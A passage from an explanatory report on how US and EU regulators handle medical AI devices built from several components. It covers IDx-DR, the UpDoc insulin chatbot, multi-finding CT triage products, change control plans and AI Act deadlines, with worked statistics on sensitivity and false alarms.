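| Sensitivity, rejected patients counted as referred | 87.7% | 88.2% |

The usual sensitivity figure went up even though the program found two fewer patients. These differences are far too small to show that either version is better, and the FDA accepted the two as equivalent. But the company tested the new component inside the whole chain and reported both best-case and worst-case results for the rejected patients. The FDA's draft guidance recommended the worst-case calculation three years later.

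In a clinic, an operator whose photograph fails the check takes another one, but the company could not retake the stored photographs from 2017. It therefore tested separately, under simulated conditions, whether untrained operators could take four good photographs with the new version.

The public documents also give different counts of rejected patients in the original trial. The article reports 33, 10 of them diseased. The FDA's 2018 summary gives 38 in one passage, also with 10 diseased, while the 2022 figures imply 31, with five diseased. None of the documents explains the differences, which are enough to move the worst-case sensitivity from 83.2% to 85.2%.

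### A cheaper camera changes the results

The 2017 figures are for an older version that used one tabletop camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024) reports a newer trial of a version for a cheaper handheld camera that takes one photograph of each eye. The trial enrolled 626 patients at eight primary care practices. Sensitivity was 81.5% and specificity was 82.2%. The program produced a result for 95.8% of patients and referred those without a result to a specialist.

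The program missed 14 of the 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease. Expert readers missed the same 14 when they had only the handheld photographs, mainly because the damage lay outside the picture. A better detector could therefore have done little about most of these errors. The paper argues for the handheld version on the grounds that clinics with less money can afford it. It calculates that this version will find more disease in total than the older one if it reaches at least 7% more patients.

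The sensitivity measured in the trial also depended heavily on the reference standard. For individual eyes, it was 97.3% when compared with experts' readings of the same handheld photographs, but 79.6% when compared with results from the wider photographs and scans. When the authors counted rejected eyes as missed, the second figure fell to 64.5%. Based on the published counts, the rejected eyes account for only about half of that fall, and a statistical correction in the 79.6% figure probably explains the rest.

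The FDA had not cleared the handheld version when the article appeared. The US device register lists the product under the 2022 clearance (AccessGUDID, *IDx-DR*).

### UpDoc: a conversation around fixed dosing rules

People who start insulin for type 2 diabetes often need several dose changes, and each can mean waiting for an appointment. UpDoc makes these changes between appointments, within limits a clinician has set. The FDA cleared it through the 510(k) route on 23 December 2025 (K253281). FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database classes it as a drug dose calculator. The company showed that UpDoc was substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older program that also calculates a patient's next insulin dose.

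FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a web portal for clinicians, an app for patients and a cloud application that contains a Conversation Service (the UpDoc Agent) and a Clinical Service. Patients can type in their glucose readings, meals, symptoms and insulin doses, or report them to the Agent by voice or chat. A glucose meter can also send readings directly. The cloud application then calculates the dose from the clinician's plan.

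For each patient, the clinician sets:

- the type of insulin, and the starting and maximum doses
- the rule for adjusting the dose and the target range for blood glucose
- what the program should do about low or high glucose and related symptoms, short of an emergency.

The company's summary, included in the clearance documents published by FDA (2025), gives more detail about the limits. Unless the clinician chooses otherwise, a single adjustment can change the dose by no more than 20%. The dose can go up only every three to 10 days, depending on the insulin, but can go down every day. Repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the program locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

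According to the company, the instructions depend "solely" on the clinician's protocol, so the conversation cannot change the formula, the target or the maximum dose. A patient could not get an instruction to take 40 units by persuading the chatbot that it sounded reasonable. This is the main advantage of putting fixed rules behind a language model. The same inputs always give the same dose, and engineers can test the calculation more thoroughly than they can test free conversation.

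The rules still depend on facts gathered in conversation. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) argues that the greatest risk is the model passing on the wrong facts, rather than inventing a dose. Suppose a patient takes 20 units, the target range is 80 to 130 mg/dL, and the plan uses the average of three morning readings, which are 118, 120 and 122. If the Agent hears "one eighteen" as 180, the average rises from 120 to about 141, and the rules could raise the dose to as much as 24 units. The calculation would be correct and within the 20% limit, but the patient did not need more insulin. Three such increases in a row would bring the dose to almost 35 units, unless the clinician's maximum stopped it sooner.

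A missed symptom could be worse. If a patient mentions feeling shaky at night and the Agent does not record it, the symptom won't trigger the program to lock. The Agent can also give patients their instructions, and it could introduce errors at that step. The public documents do not establish whether it must repeat the calculated dose word for word. The app separately displays the current instructions, so a careful patient could notice a difference.

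### What each company had to test

IDx-DR was a new type of device, so the company needed a De Novo classification and a clinical trial. The FDA then set binding special controls that require much of the same kind of evidence for later devices of that type. These controls require clinical testing under the expected conditions of use and measurement of how results vary between users and cameras. Companies must also have measures to manage the failure of "any subsystem components".

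UpDoc needed much less evidence. The FDA regulates it under an old rule for calculators that predict lung function, which Innolitics notes has no detailed list of special controls. The company did no clinical testing, and the FDA marked clinical studies as "not applicable". UpDoc's evidence consisted of software tests, cybersecurity tests and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely. The FDA concluded that they could, but the summary does not include the number of participants or their error rates.

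This is reasonable for the dosing rules, which do much the same job as those in d-Nav. It is less convincing for the conversation, since d-Nav's patients entered their data on a keypad. Useful evidence would show how often the Agent records the right number or symptom when people have different accents, speak in noisy rooms or give unclear answers, and how often an error leads to a wrong dose. The company may have given the FDA such results in its software or usability tests, but the public documents contain none.

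In its launch announcement, the company refers to a clinical trial that its founders led at Stanford. According to Innolitics, that trial tested a voice-based system for managing insulin and ended in December 2022. It may support the general idea, but it was not part of the clinical evidence for the clearance and provides little evidence about the present Agent's accuracy.

### Does UpDoc contain generative AI?

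UpDoc (2026) announced in June that the FDA had cleared the first medical software with "patient-facing large language models". In September, however, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. A spokesperson for the US health department told the publication that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI-enabled device. The article quoted UpDoc's chief executive on another matter but did not discuss the company's claim.

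It now seems unlikely that the announcement concerned a newer product, a possibility the consultancy Innolitics raised at the time. HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026) and *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, both connect the announcement to the December clearance. By August, Innolitics was also citing K253281 as a cleared language-model function in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

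The contents of the version the FDA reviewed are harder to establish. The agency's documents describe voice and chat but do not identify a language model, its supplier or its version. Software can collect numbers by voice without generative AI. Innolitics cites January 2024 press reports that UpDoc used several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's MedLM, but those reports appeared almost two years before the clearance.

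The FDA may also count a device as generative only if the generative model produces the medical output. In UpDoc, fixed rules produce the dose, so this reading would reconcile the statements. However, the FDA includes the Conversation Service as a component in its own description of the device.

UpDoc is therefore consistent with the narrower claim that the FDA has yet to authorise generative AI to make a medical decision. But if the company's account is correct, UpDoc contradicts the broader claim that no authorised device contains a generative model, and casts doubt on the Congressional Research Service's finding that no authorised device appeared to use generative AI.

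### Tracing a result

Both companies gave the FDA documents on design traceability. The public evidence on output traceability is thinner.

IDx-DR's server logs information about each transaction. Since the 2022 version, the program has also shown the user which version of the analysis software is running. That one version number covers the quality check, the lesion detectors and the final decision, which is enough to identify the release. To find out why the program missed disease in a patient, an investigator would also need the photographs and each detector's output. The public summaries do not specify whether the log includes them.

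UpDoc keeps dated histories of glucose readings, symptoms, meals, insulin doses and instructions, as well as the clinician's changes to the plan. A reviewer could use these to recalculate a dose and check that the rules worked. But if the log contains a reading of 180, a reviewer can't tell from the log whether the patient said 180 or the Agent misheard. Checking that would require the recording or transcript, along with the language model's version and settings, and the FDA's documents mention none of these. The "full audit trails" the agency refers to cover the company's changes to the software, not conversations with individual patients.

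### After release

The FDA published no requirement for either company to measure its product's accuracy in routine use. The special controls for retinal software do not include one, and UpDoc's clearance letter lists only general duties, such as reporting adverse events and following the quality rules.

Adverse-event reports are a poor way to find missed disease. FDA's *TPLC* page for all retinopathy detection devices of this type shows a single report, from 2025. The maker of IDx-DR says more than 1,000 clinics have the product, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review. At a sensitivity of 87%, some of these clinics' patients with the disease will get a negative result, but the clinics have no second reading to compare it with. Counting the patients whose images the device rejects at each clinic would be easier, and could reveal a dirty lens or a poorly trained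 operator.

UpDoc's review of repeated dose decreases protects individual patients, but it may not reveal to the company that the Agent has started to misrecognize speech more often. The company could detect this by comparing spoken readings with those from connected meters.

The FDA also authorised a plan for certain later changes to UpDoc, including new languages and new ways to enter data. Every change must leave the dosing logic deterministic, and readings imported from a new source must match manually entered values exactly. The plan does not cover replacing the language model. If a supplier withdrew or altered the model, the company would have to decide whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If it could, the company would need a new clearance.

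## One scan read for many findings

In a chain such as IDx-DR, an early component can spoil the input for the next one. When detectors instead examine the same scan in parallel, together they can raise false alarms about a large share of healthy patients, even if each detector is accurate.

Two products that check CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis for urgent conditions are good examples of the problem because detailed summaries of their tests are public. The FDA cleared a2z-Unified-Triage, from a2z Radiology AI, for seven findings in November 2025, and Aidoc's BriefCase-Triage: CARE Multi-triage CT Body for 11 findings in January 2026. Both are triage devices cleared through the 510(k) pathway. They alert staff to suspicious scans so that a radiologist can read them sooner, but the radiologist still reads every scan in full.

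### From one scan to one worklist

Aidoc's software takes a scan from the hospital's system, removes the patient's identity, uploads the scan to the cloud and analyses it. According to FDA's clearance summary, the detection module is "locked", meaning that it does not keep learning in use. Aidoc made the module by fine-tuning a foundation model, or training it further for a specific task. The software flags each suspected finding separately, with a small preview image, and any single flag marks the scan for priority.

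The a2z product uses several deep-learning models to return a yes or no for each of the seven findings and identify the image slice most likely to show the problem. In its summary, republished by Innolitics, the company does not explain how much the models share. The hospital's system or another company's platform turns the results into notifications, so the number of interruptions depends partly on software outside the device.

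Binding special controls for this type of device require tests of the software on its own, evidence of effective triage and a description of "each major component or block". The public summaries contain little about the components but give results for each finding.

### How accurate each detector was

Aidoc tested its device on 1,769 stored scans from six US sites. It used 280 scans for each finding, and some scans served for more than one. Three senior radiologists established the correct answers. These are the results at the default setting:

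| Aidoc finding | Scans with / without it | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverticulitis | 146 / 134 | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| Abscess | 139 / 141 | 95.0% | 95.7% |
| Appendicitis | 141 / 139 | 97.9% | 97.8% |
| Intestinal ischaemia or gas in the bowel wall | 146 / 134 | 96.6% | 96.3% |
| Obstructing kidney stone | 150 / 130 | 94.0% | 96.9% |
| Small bowel obstruction | 154 / 126 | 95.5% | 96.0% |
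| Large bowel obstruction | 145 / 135 | 97.9% | 99.3% |
| Spleen injury | 140 / 140 | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| Liver injury | 140 / 140 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Kidney injury | 140 / 140 | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Pelvic fracture | 143 / 137 | 96.5% | 96.4% |

The a2z test used the same 675 scans from 12 sites for all seven findings. The company excluded three other scans because they failed quality control. Most findings have several settings. The table shows the "balanced" setting for every finding except hydronephrosis (a swollen kidney), which has only a high-sensitivity setting.

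| a2z finding | Scans with / without it | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute cholecystitis | 77 / 598 | 92.2% | 95.8% |
| Acute pancreatitis | 99 / 576 | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Unruptured aortic aneurysm | 76 / 599 | 97.4% | 97.5% |
| Acute diverticulitis | 76 / 599 | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| Free air | 112 / 563 | 89.3% | 88.6% |
| Hydronephrosis | 97 / 578 | 89.7% | 92.9% |
| Small bowel obstruction | 99 / 576 | 88.9% | 98.1% |

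Aidoc's device took an average of 45 seconds to send a correct alert, compared with 10.7 seconds for the older single-finding device that Aidoc named as its equivalent. The a2z device took 58 seconds on average. These times are short compared with a typical wait for a radiologist, but they cover only the software. Neither summary reports how much sooner a radiologist opened the scan.

### The missing figure: how many healthy patients get an alert

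Neither summary reports what share of patients with none of the conditions receive at least one alert. This figure matters to the people reading the scans, and results for single findings can hide it.

If ten detectors each have 95% specificity and their errors are independent, a patient with none of the conditions has a 59.9% chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting no false alarms. About 40% of such patients therefore get at least one. With 14 detectors, the share is 51%.

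Correlated errors change how many patients receive false alarms, but not the total number of false alarms. Among 1,000 healthy patients, ten such detectors raise 500 false alarms on average. If the errors are independent, about 401 patients receive at least one. If all ten detectors are always wrong about the same patients, only 50 patients are affected, with ten false alarms each. If no two detectors are ever wrong about the same patient, 500 patients are affected. Detectors built on one model probably share some errors, for instance on scans blurred by movement, which would put the number of affected patients below 401.

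The same calculation with Aidoc's published specificities gives 24% if errors are independent, with a possible range of 4% to 27%. For the a2z device it gives 29%, with a range of 11% to 33%. These are rough estimates, because a scan without appendicitis can still show another disease, and the detectors may perform differently on patients with none of the listed conditions. In the a2z test, the seven findings occurred 636 times in 675 scans, so the test may have included few such patients.

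a2z could calculate the real figure from its existing data, since it checked every scan for all seven findings. Aidoc might need its radiologists to do more work, because each of its scans was used for fewer than two findings on average.

Aidoc advertises a roughly tenfold reduction in false alerts. The FDA summary contains no comparison that would support this.

### Rare conditions and longer queues

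Both companies chose their test scans so that the conditions were common. About half of Aidoc's scans for each finding were positive. In an ordinary hospital, most of these conditions are much rarer, so a larger share of the alerts will be wrong.

In the test, for example, the a2z detector found 100 of the 112 cases of free air (gas outside the bowel, often a sign of perforation). It also raised 64 false alarms, so 61% of its alerts were correct. If only 1% of a hospital's scans showed free air, the detector would find about nine of the ten cases in 1,000 scans and raise 113 false alarms, so only 7% of its alerts would be correct. If each of Aidoc's 11 findings also appeared in 1% of scans, 1,000 scans would produce about 107 correct alerts and 263 false ones.

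False alarms also make triage less effective. Suppose 20 scans are waiting, one of them shows an emergency, and a radiologist needs ten minutes for each. If the radiologist reads them in random order, the urgent scan waits 95 minutes on average. If the software flags it along with 24% of the others, and the radiologist reads the flagged scans first, the average wait falls to just over 20 minutes.

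Aidoc offers four other settings for each finding. At the most sensitive settings, the published specificities imply that 56% of healthy patients would get a false alert if errors are independent, and the urgent scan would wait more than 50 minutes. At the most specific settings, about 3.5% would get a false alert and the scan would wait about three minutes, but sensitivity falls to 88% for small bowel obstruction and obstructing kidney stones.

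A radiologist can read only one scan at a time, so moving some scans forward makes the rest wait longer, even though both companies stress that their software never moves a scan down the list. In this example, an urgent scan that the software missed would wait almost two hours at Aidoc's default settings, instead of 95 minutes.

### Passing a test by luck

Testing many findings makes it more likely that a weak detector passes by luck, a problem statisticians call multiplicity. If a company can drop the findings that fail and sell the rest, it needs a stricter threshold for each finding. It needs no such correction if one failure blocks the whole device.

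Both companies set a target for each finding, and every finding in the cleared devices met its target. Neither summary states whether all the findings had to pass, or whether the company tested other findings and dropped them.

The main target was an AUC above 0.95. AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a random scan with the condition than to a random scan without it. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing has an AUC of 0.5. For a later Aidoc device with four findings, Innolitics lists a stricter target that requires the lower end of the AUC's 95% confidence interval to exceed 0.95.

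All 11 findings in the January device would also meet the stricter form, most comfortably. The weakest is small bowel obstruction, with an AUC of 0.974 and an interval from 0.952 to 0.991. If Aidoc had needed to correct for 11 separate tests by dividing the usual 2.5% allowance for passing by chance equally among them, the lower end of that interval would have dropped to roughly 0.94, and only this finding would have failed.

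A company may also pick its best findings before the final test. *a2z-1 for Multi-Disease Detection in Abdomen-Pelvis CT* (Rajpurkar, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) reported an average AUC of 0.931 for an earlier a2z model that covered 21 findings. Choosing the strongest findings from results like these does no harm if the company then tests them on new patients, because luck on the first scans does not carry over. According to the a2z summary, no patient was in both the development and the test data.

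Aidoc chose its extra settings by their sensitivity and specificity, but the summary does not specify which scans the company used to choose them. If Aidoc used the test scans, the published figures for those settings are probably slightly too high.

None of these precautions limits the total number of false alarms. Both companies also had a specificity target of 80%, though a2z applied it to only two of its findings. Eleven independent detectors that only just met that target would each pass, but together they would raise at least one false alarm in about 91% of healthy patients.

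### One authorisation or many?

There is a strong practical case for a single authorisation. A hospital connects one product to its scanners and worklist instead of 11, and one company is responsible for all the results. Aidoc also argues that a foundation model makes new products faster to develop. Its four-finding device was cleared in February 2026, only seven weeks after its 11-finding device. In January, Imaging Technology News (2026) reported that Aidoc expected to extend its foundation model to all CT and X-ray work within 18 months.

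Separate authorisations would not reduce the alert load, because a hospital that bought 11 single-finding products would get the same false alarms. According to Imaging Technology News' *a2z Radiology Receives FDA Approval of a2z-Omni-Triage* (2026), a2z has three cleared devices, each with its own definitions and tests, that together cover 26 findings on the same type of scan. Some findings overlap. For example, two of the devices look for hydronephrosis, so a hospital that runs both could get two alerts about one kidney. Twenty-six independent detectors, each with 95% specificity, would raise at least one false alarm for about 74% of healthy patients. No single clearance would show that combined rate, so separate authorisations could make the problem harder to see.

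Aidoc also sells a larger package than the device in the FDA summary, combining the 11 findings with three that the FDA had cleared earlier (Aidoc, 2026). One of these three is free abdominal gas, which Aidoc tested separately on 394 cases, according to Innolitics. If that detector had a specificity of 95%, adding it alone would raise the estimate for healthy patients from 24% to about 27%.

A single authorisation therefore seems the better arrangement, provided the FDA asks for a result for the whole panel. The 510(k) route does not naturally lead the FDA to ask for one. Aidoc compared its device with one that detects only tears in the wall of the aorta, and argued that the differences raised no new questions of safety or effectiveness. That is reasonable for the accuracy of each detector, but the combined alert load is a new question because the older device had only one kind of alert.

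The need for a panel figure will grow. *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) describes a tool in development that would draft reports covering more than 100 findings. To keep false findings out of 90% of healthy patients' reports, 100 independent detectors would each need a specificity of about 99.9%. A test with 140 negative scans cannot establish that, because even with no false alarms, the lower end of the confidence interval would be only about 97.4%. Raising it to 99.9% would take roughly 3,700 negative scans without a false alarm.

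### When the shared model is wrong

A shared model also creates a risk that all 11 detectors get worse at once. This could happen if a hospital changes its scanning protocol and the foundation model handles the new images badly. None of the detectors would then serve as a check on the others. Separate models trained on similar scans might also fail together, but they would have fewer parts in common.

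The fault could also affect other products. Aidoc fine-tuned its aortic device and its four-finding device from a foundation model too. The FDA summary does not identify the version used for each, so an outsider cannot tell which clearances a fault would affect. Repairing the model would help every finding, but Aidoc would have to retest them all. FDA's database entry shows no change control plan for Aidoc's clearance, while a2z has one for its seven findings.

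An investigator tracing an alert would need the software version and the setting used for that finding. Aidoc's preview images carry the date and time, and a2z's results identify the key images. Neither summary lists a version number or a setting as part of the output. With five settings for each of 11 findings, a hospital that could choose each setting separately would have almost 49 million possible combinations.

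The special controls do not require either company to monitor accuracy after release, and counting alerts would be a weak substitute. In the example with 1% prevalence, 1,000 scans a month produce about 370 alerts. If a fault in the shared model removed a fifth of the correct alerts, the total would fall by only 21, about as much as it varies by chance from month to month. Comparing the alerts with the radiologists' final reports would reveal the fault much sooner, because the missed cases would appear under all 11 findings at once.

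## How the FDA lets a maker replace one model in an authorised device

A manufacturer can make a device worse by improving one of its models, because engineers set up the other components to suit the old model. In an imaginary program for chest X-rays, a quality checker rejects poor images, a detector scores the rest for signs of a collapsed lung, and a report writer drafts a sentence for the radiologist. The report writer mentions a collapsed lung whenever the score is above 0.50.

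Suppose 1,000 patients have acceptable X-rays and 100 of them have a collapsed lung. With the old detector, the program reports 90 of the 100 and raises 45 false alarms. The company then retrains the detector. The new version is better at distinguishing patients with a collapsed lung from those without, but its scores tend to be lower. If the company keeps the old threshold of 0.50, the program reports only 80 of the 100, ten fewer than before, with nine false alarms. If it lowers the threshold to 0.35, the program reports 94, with the same 45 false alarms as the old detector.

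### When a change needs a new submission

By default, binding FDA regulations require the manufacturer of a 510(k) device to submit a new notification before making a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or a major change to its intended use. The rule for devices with premarket approval is broader, requiring a supplement to the approval for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions. The manufacturer makes the initial decision about whether a change needs a submission. If it decides that none is needed, it documents the change in its quality system.

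The retrained detector would probably need a new submission because it changes which patients the program reports. The maker of IDx-DR obtained a new clearance in 2022 for the version with the new quality check. Requiring new submissions suits devices that rarely change. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, whereas AI devices are likely to change throughout their use.

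In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main US device statute. The section is the legal basis for predetermined change control plans, which the FDA authorises together with a device so that the planned changes need no new submission. The device must keep its intended use, and a 510(k) device must remain substantially equivalent to the older device it was originally compared with. If another company later compares its own device with the changed one, it must use the version the FDA reviewed, not one changed under the plan.

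The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, final guidance from December 2024, explains what a plan should contain. The current version is the August 2025 reissue, which removed references to Biden-era AI policy, according to The FDA Group's *RA/QA News Roll* (2025). Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe an August text with the same main subjects as the earlier one, including when a change still needs a submission. A separate draft from August 2024 extends change control plans to devices without AI, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*.

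The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that uses an authorised plan must follow that plan. According to the FDA, departing from it would generally make the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the agency could respond with a seizure or an injunction.

### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends keeping this list to a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. Suitable changes include retraining a model to improve its accuracy, accepting images from new scanners, and improving performance in a particular group of patients. The company should also state how often it expects to update the device, whether software will make the changes automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

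The second part is the modification protocol, which covers four subjects:

- **Data management:** how the company will collect and label new data, and how it will keep test data away from the developers.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the software may change, what will trigger retraining, and how the company will avoid affecting other components.
- **Performance evaluation:** the tests, the statistical methods and the acceptance criteria, all fixed in advance. The company should commit to recording any failure it cannot resolve and to withholding that change.
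- **Update procedures:** how the company will install the new version, inform users, revise the labelling and monitor the results.

A table can link each change to the methods that apply to it, which gives the plan its own design traceability.

The third part, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change on its own, compared with the unmodified device. It should also explain how one change affects another, their combined effect, and how the changes affect the device's hardware and other software functions. This is the most direct advice the FDA gives on interactions between components. For functions it doesn't review, the FDA refers companies to its policy on multiple-function products.

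### How small changes add up

The FDA recommends that companies test the entire device, where applicable, after each change and "in aggregate" for all the planned changes. They should compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. The comparison with the original prevents a slow decline. If a plan accepts any version whose sensitivity is at most two percentage points below the previous version's, five updates could reduce sensitivity from 90% to 80% without a failed test. If the same limit also applies to the original device, sensitivity can't fall below 88%.

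Combinations of changes are harder to assess in advance. A plan with five optional changes allows 31 new versions of the device. An impact assessment that considers each change alone and then all five together covers only six of them. Testing the whole device before each release fills most of this gap, because the company tests the combination it is about to sell. But if the plan lets hospitals have different versions, the company may have several combinations in use at once and needs evidence for each.

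### Retraining the detector under a plan

Suppose the plan for the chest X-ray program lets the company retrain the detector, adjust its threshold and change the order of the listed findings. The company has 2,000 test X-rays that the developers have never seen, 400 of which show a collapsed lung on one side. The plan might set out the following steps, with acceptance criteria that the company proposed and the FDA reviewed.

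| Step | What the company does | What the plan requires |
|---|---|---|
| Component test | Runs the old and new detectors on the X-rays that the quality checker accepts | Sensitivity at least as high as before, with no more false alarms |
| End-to-end regression test | Runs all 2,000 X-rays through the complete old and new programs | At least as many correct reports as the original and current versions, and no more than four that name the wrong side |
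| Version record | Records the versions of all three components, the threshold and the date each hospital switched | A release number on every report that leads back to this record |
| Notice to users | Sends release notes and updates the instructions | The new performance figures, the reason for the update and any known problems |

A regression test checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. In this example, it catches a fault that the component test misses. The quality checker rejects 20 of the 400 X-rays that show a collapsed lung. Of the other 380, the old detector finds 342 and the new one finds 357. The new detector also raises no more false alarms than the old one, so it passes the component test.

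However, the new detector sometimes marks a second, doubtful area on the other side of the chest, and the report writer describes whichever area comes first in the list. As a result, 20 reports name the wrong side, up from two. Correct reports fall from 340 to 337, even though the detector finds 15 more patients. A doctor who relied on one of those 20 reports could put a drain into the wrong side of the chest.

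The company cannot release this version. But the plan covers changes to the order of the findings, so the company can list the most certain one first and test again. If only two wrong-side reports remain, the program produces 355 correct reports and passes. Ideally, the second test would use new X-rays, because developers who learn too much from the first test can end up fitting the program to it. The FDA asks companies how they will prevent this if they reuse test data.

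Without the separate limit on wrong-side reports, the faulty version would probably have passed. The share of correct reports fell from 85% to 84.3%, and the plan allowed a fall of up to five percentage points.

The version record also has to include the threshold. If a problem appears after release and the company restores the old detector, it must also restore the old threshold of 0.50, because the old detector would raise more false alarms at 0.35. In an appendix of example questions, the FDA asks whether the company has criteria for going back to an earlier version, how users will see version information when they review results, and whether the company will rerun earlier patients' data and tell users about important differences. These questions are prompts, so the FDA could authorise a company's plan even if the company doesn't do all of this.

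### A change that falls outside the plan

If the company had needed to rewrite the report writer to fix the wrong-side error, the plan would not have covered the change. The company would have had to apply the ordinary rule, and would probably have needed a new submission because the radiologist reads the report writer's output directly.

In one FDA example, software looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays. Its plan allows retraining for higher sensitivity and use with more X-ray machines. The company then uses the same images to train the software to find collapsed lungs as well. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but it needs a new submission because the plan did not include it.

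A company can also go outside its plan by making an allowed change with a method that isn't in its protocol. In another example, software recommends ventilator settings, and its plan allows retraining for patients with a particular condition. The company retrains the model but cannot use the reference standard in its protocol, so it establishes the correct answers another way. This change also needs a new submission. A supplier's unannounced update to a rented model would raise a similar problem, since the manufacturer could not have carried out its protocol before the model changed.

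### A second model added under a real plan

IMVARIA's Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a plan for updates. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update under that plan that added a second model. The new model uses the scan and the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and the program combines its output with the original model's. If the lung-capacity measurement is missing, the program uses the original model alone.

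The company ran both versions on the 300 patients from the study behind the original authorisation. The new version found 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34 for the old one, raising sensitivity from 41.0% to 44.6%. It produced 26 false alarms instead of 29, raising specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. These small gains could be due to chance, but the plan only required the new version to meet the original performance targets and be less than ten percentage points worse than the old one.

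That margin is generous, because a fall in sensitivity from 41% to just above 31% would mean finding almost a quarter fewer patients than the old version did. The confidence interval for the actual change in sensitivity was −1.2 to +9.1 points, much better than this limit.

Using the same patients made the comparison more precise, because any difference had to come from the software. The company kept these patients out of the training data, but the evidence would still get weaker with each further update tested on the same 300 patients.

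The overall figures cover the combined system, including the 29 patients who went through the original model alone. That model detected the disease in five of the eight patients in this group who had it, but eight cases are too few to show whether it works as well in this group. The design also makes outputs harder to trace, because the same release can analyse two patients' scans on the same day through different models. Each patient's record therefore needs to show which route the program took.

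### Few devices have a plan

Most AI devices have no plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found one for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Other counts differ widely:

- *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 AI devices from 2024 alone, or 16.7%.
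- Carvalho and colleagues (2025) counted only 15 AI devices with plans up to the end of 2024.
- *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* (2026) found 34 in radiology, of which 22 received clearance in 2025.

These figures cannot all be right if the studies counted the same thing. The 28 devices from 2024 and the 22 radiology devices from 2025 add up to 50, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years. The FDA's records may partly explain the discrepancy. For nine of the 34 radiology devices, the agency's database did not match the device's own summary, and the researchers had to resolve the mismatch by hand.

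*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 72% of the plans in the study by Dabek and colleagues had public summaries covering all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how the company would notify users. Among devices with a notification plan, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, and only 30% on writing to users directly. A hospital that doesn't reread the instructions could therefore miss that a detector has changed.

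In the radiology review, the summaries scored an average of five out of eight for completeness. None stated how much drift would trigger retraining. A company may have given the FDA such a figure in confidence, but a hospital can't use it to judge when an update is due.

Dabek and colleagues call the low use of plans a possible "missed opportunity" and say that the barriers remain unidentified. The initial work may be one, as Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025) notes that plans take more work at the start than ordinary submissions. Another is that a company must know in advance what it will want to change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, an article on a European proposal to adopt similar plans, points out that makers of innovative AI devices often cannot predict this when they apply. A company whose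 device combines several models may be able to plan the retraining of its own detector years ahead, but is much less likely to know which new component it will want to add.

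## How European Union law treats modules, suppliers and event logs

A company that sells a combined system in the European Union must follow two laws. The Medical Device Regulation (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, 2017) governs the product as a device. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" AI systems, a category that covers most AI devices. Unlike US device law, it also places duties on companies that supply models to device manufacturers. However, most of these duties do not apply to devices until August 2028, and a pending reform may remove some of them before then.

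### Which duties apply now and which start in 2028

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 August 2028 because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. For uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, the new date is 2 December 2027. The list includes emergency patient triage, so a triage device might have to meet the December 2027 date.

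Most of the harmonised standards are still missing. A company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirement it covers. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one such standard exists so far, and it covers quality management, not event logs.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Device regulation: safe combinations, control of suppliers, monitoring after release | 26 May 2021 |
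| AI Act, Article 53: information from suppliers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models released before August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 72: monitoring after release | 2 August 2026 on paper, 2 August 2028 in practice for devices |
| AI Act, Articles 11, 12, 19, 25, 26 and 43: technical documentation, event logs, supplier agreements, hospitals' duties, assessment of changes | 2 August 2028 |

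Some devices with certificates under the older directives have until the end of 2027 or 2028 to meet the device regulation in full. Article 72 of the AI Act has two dates because lawmakers did not postpone it, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes devices high-risk does not start until 2028.

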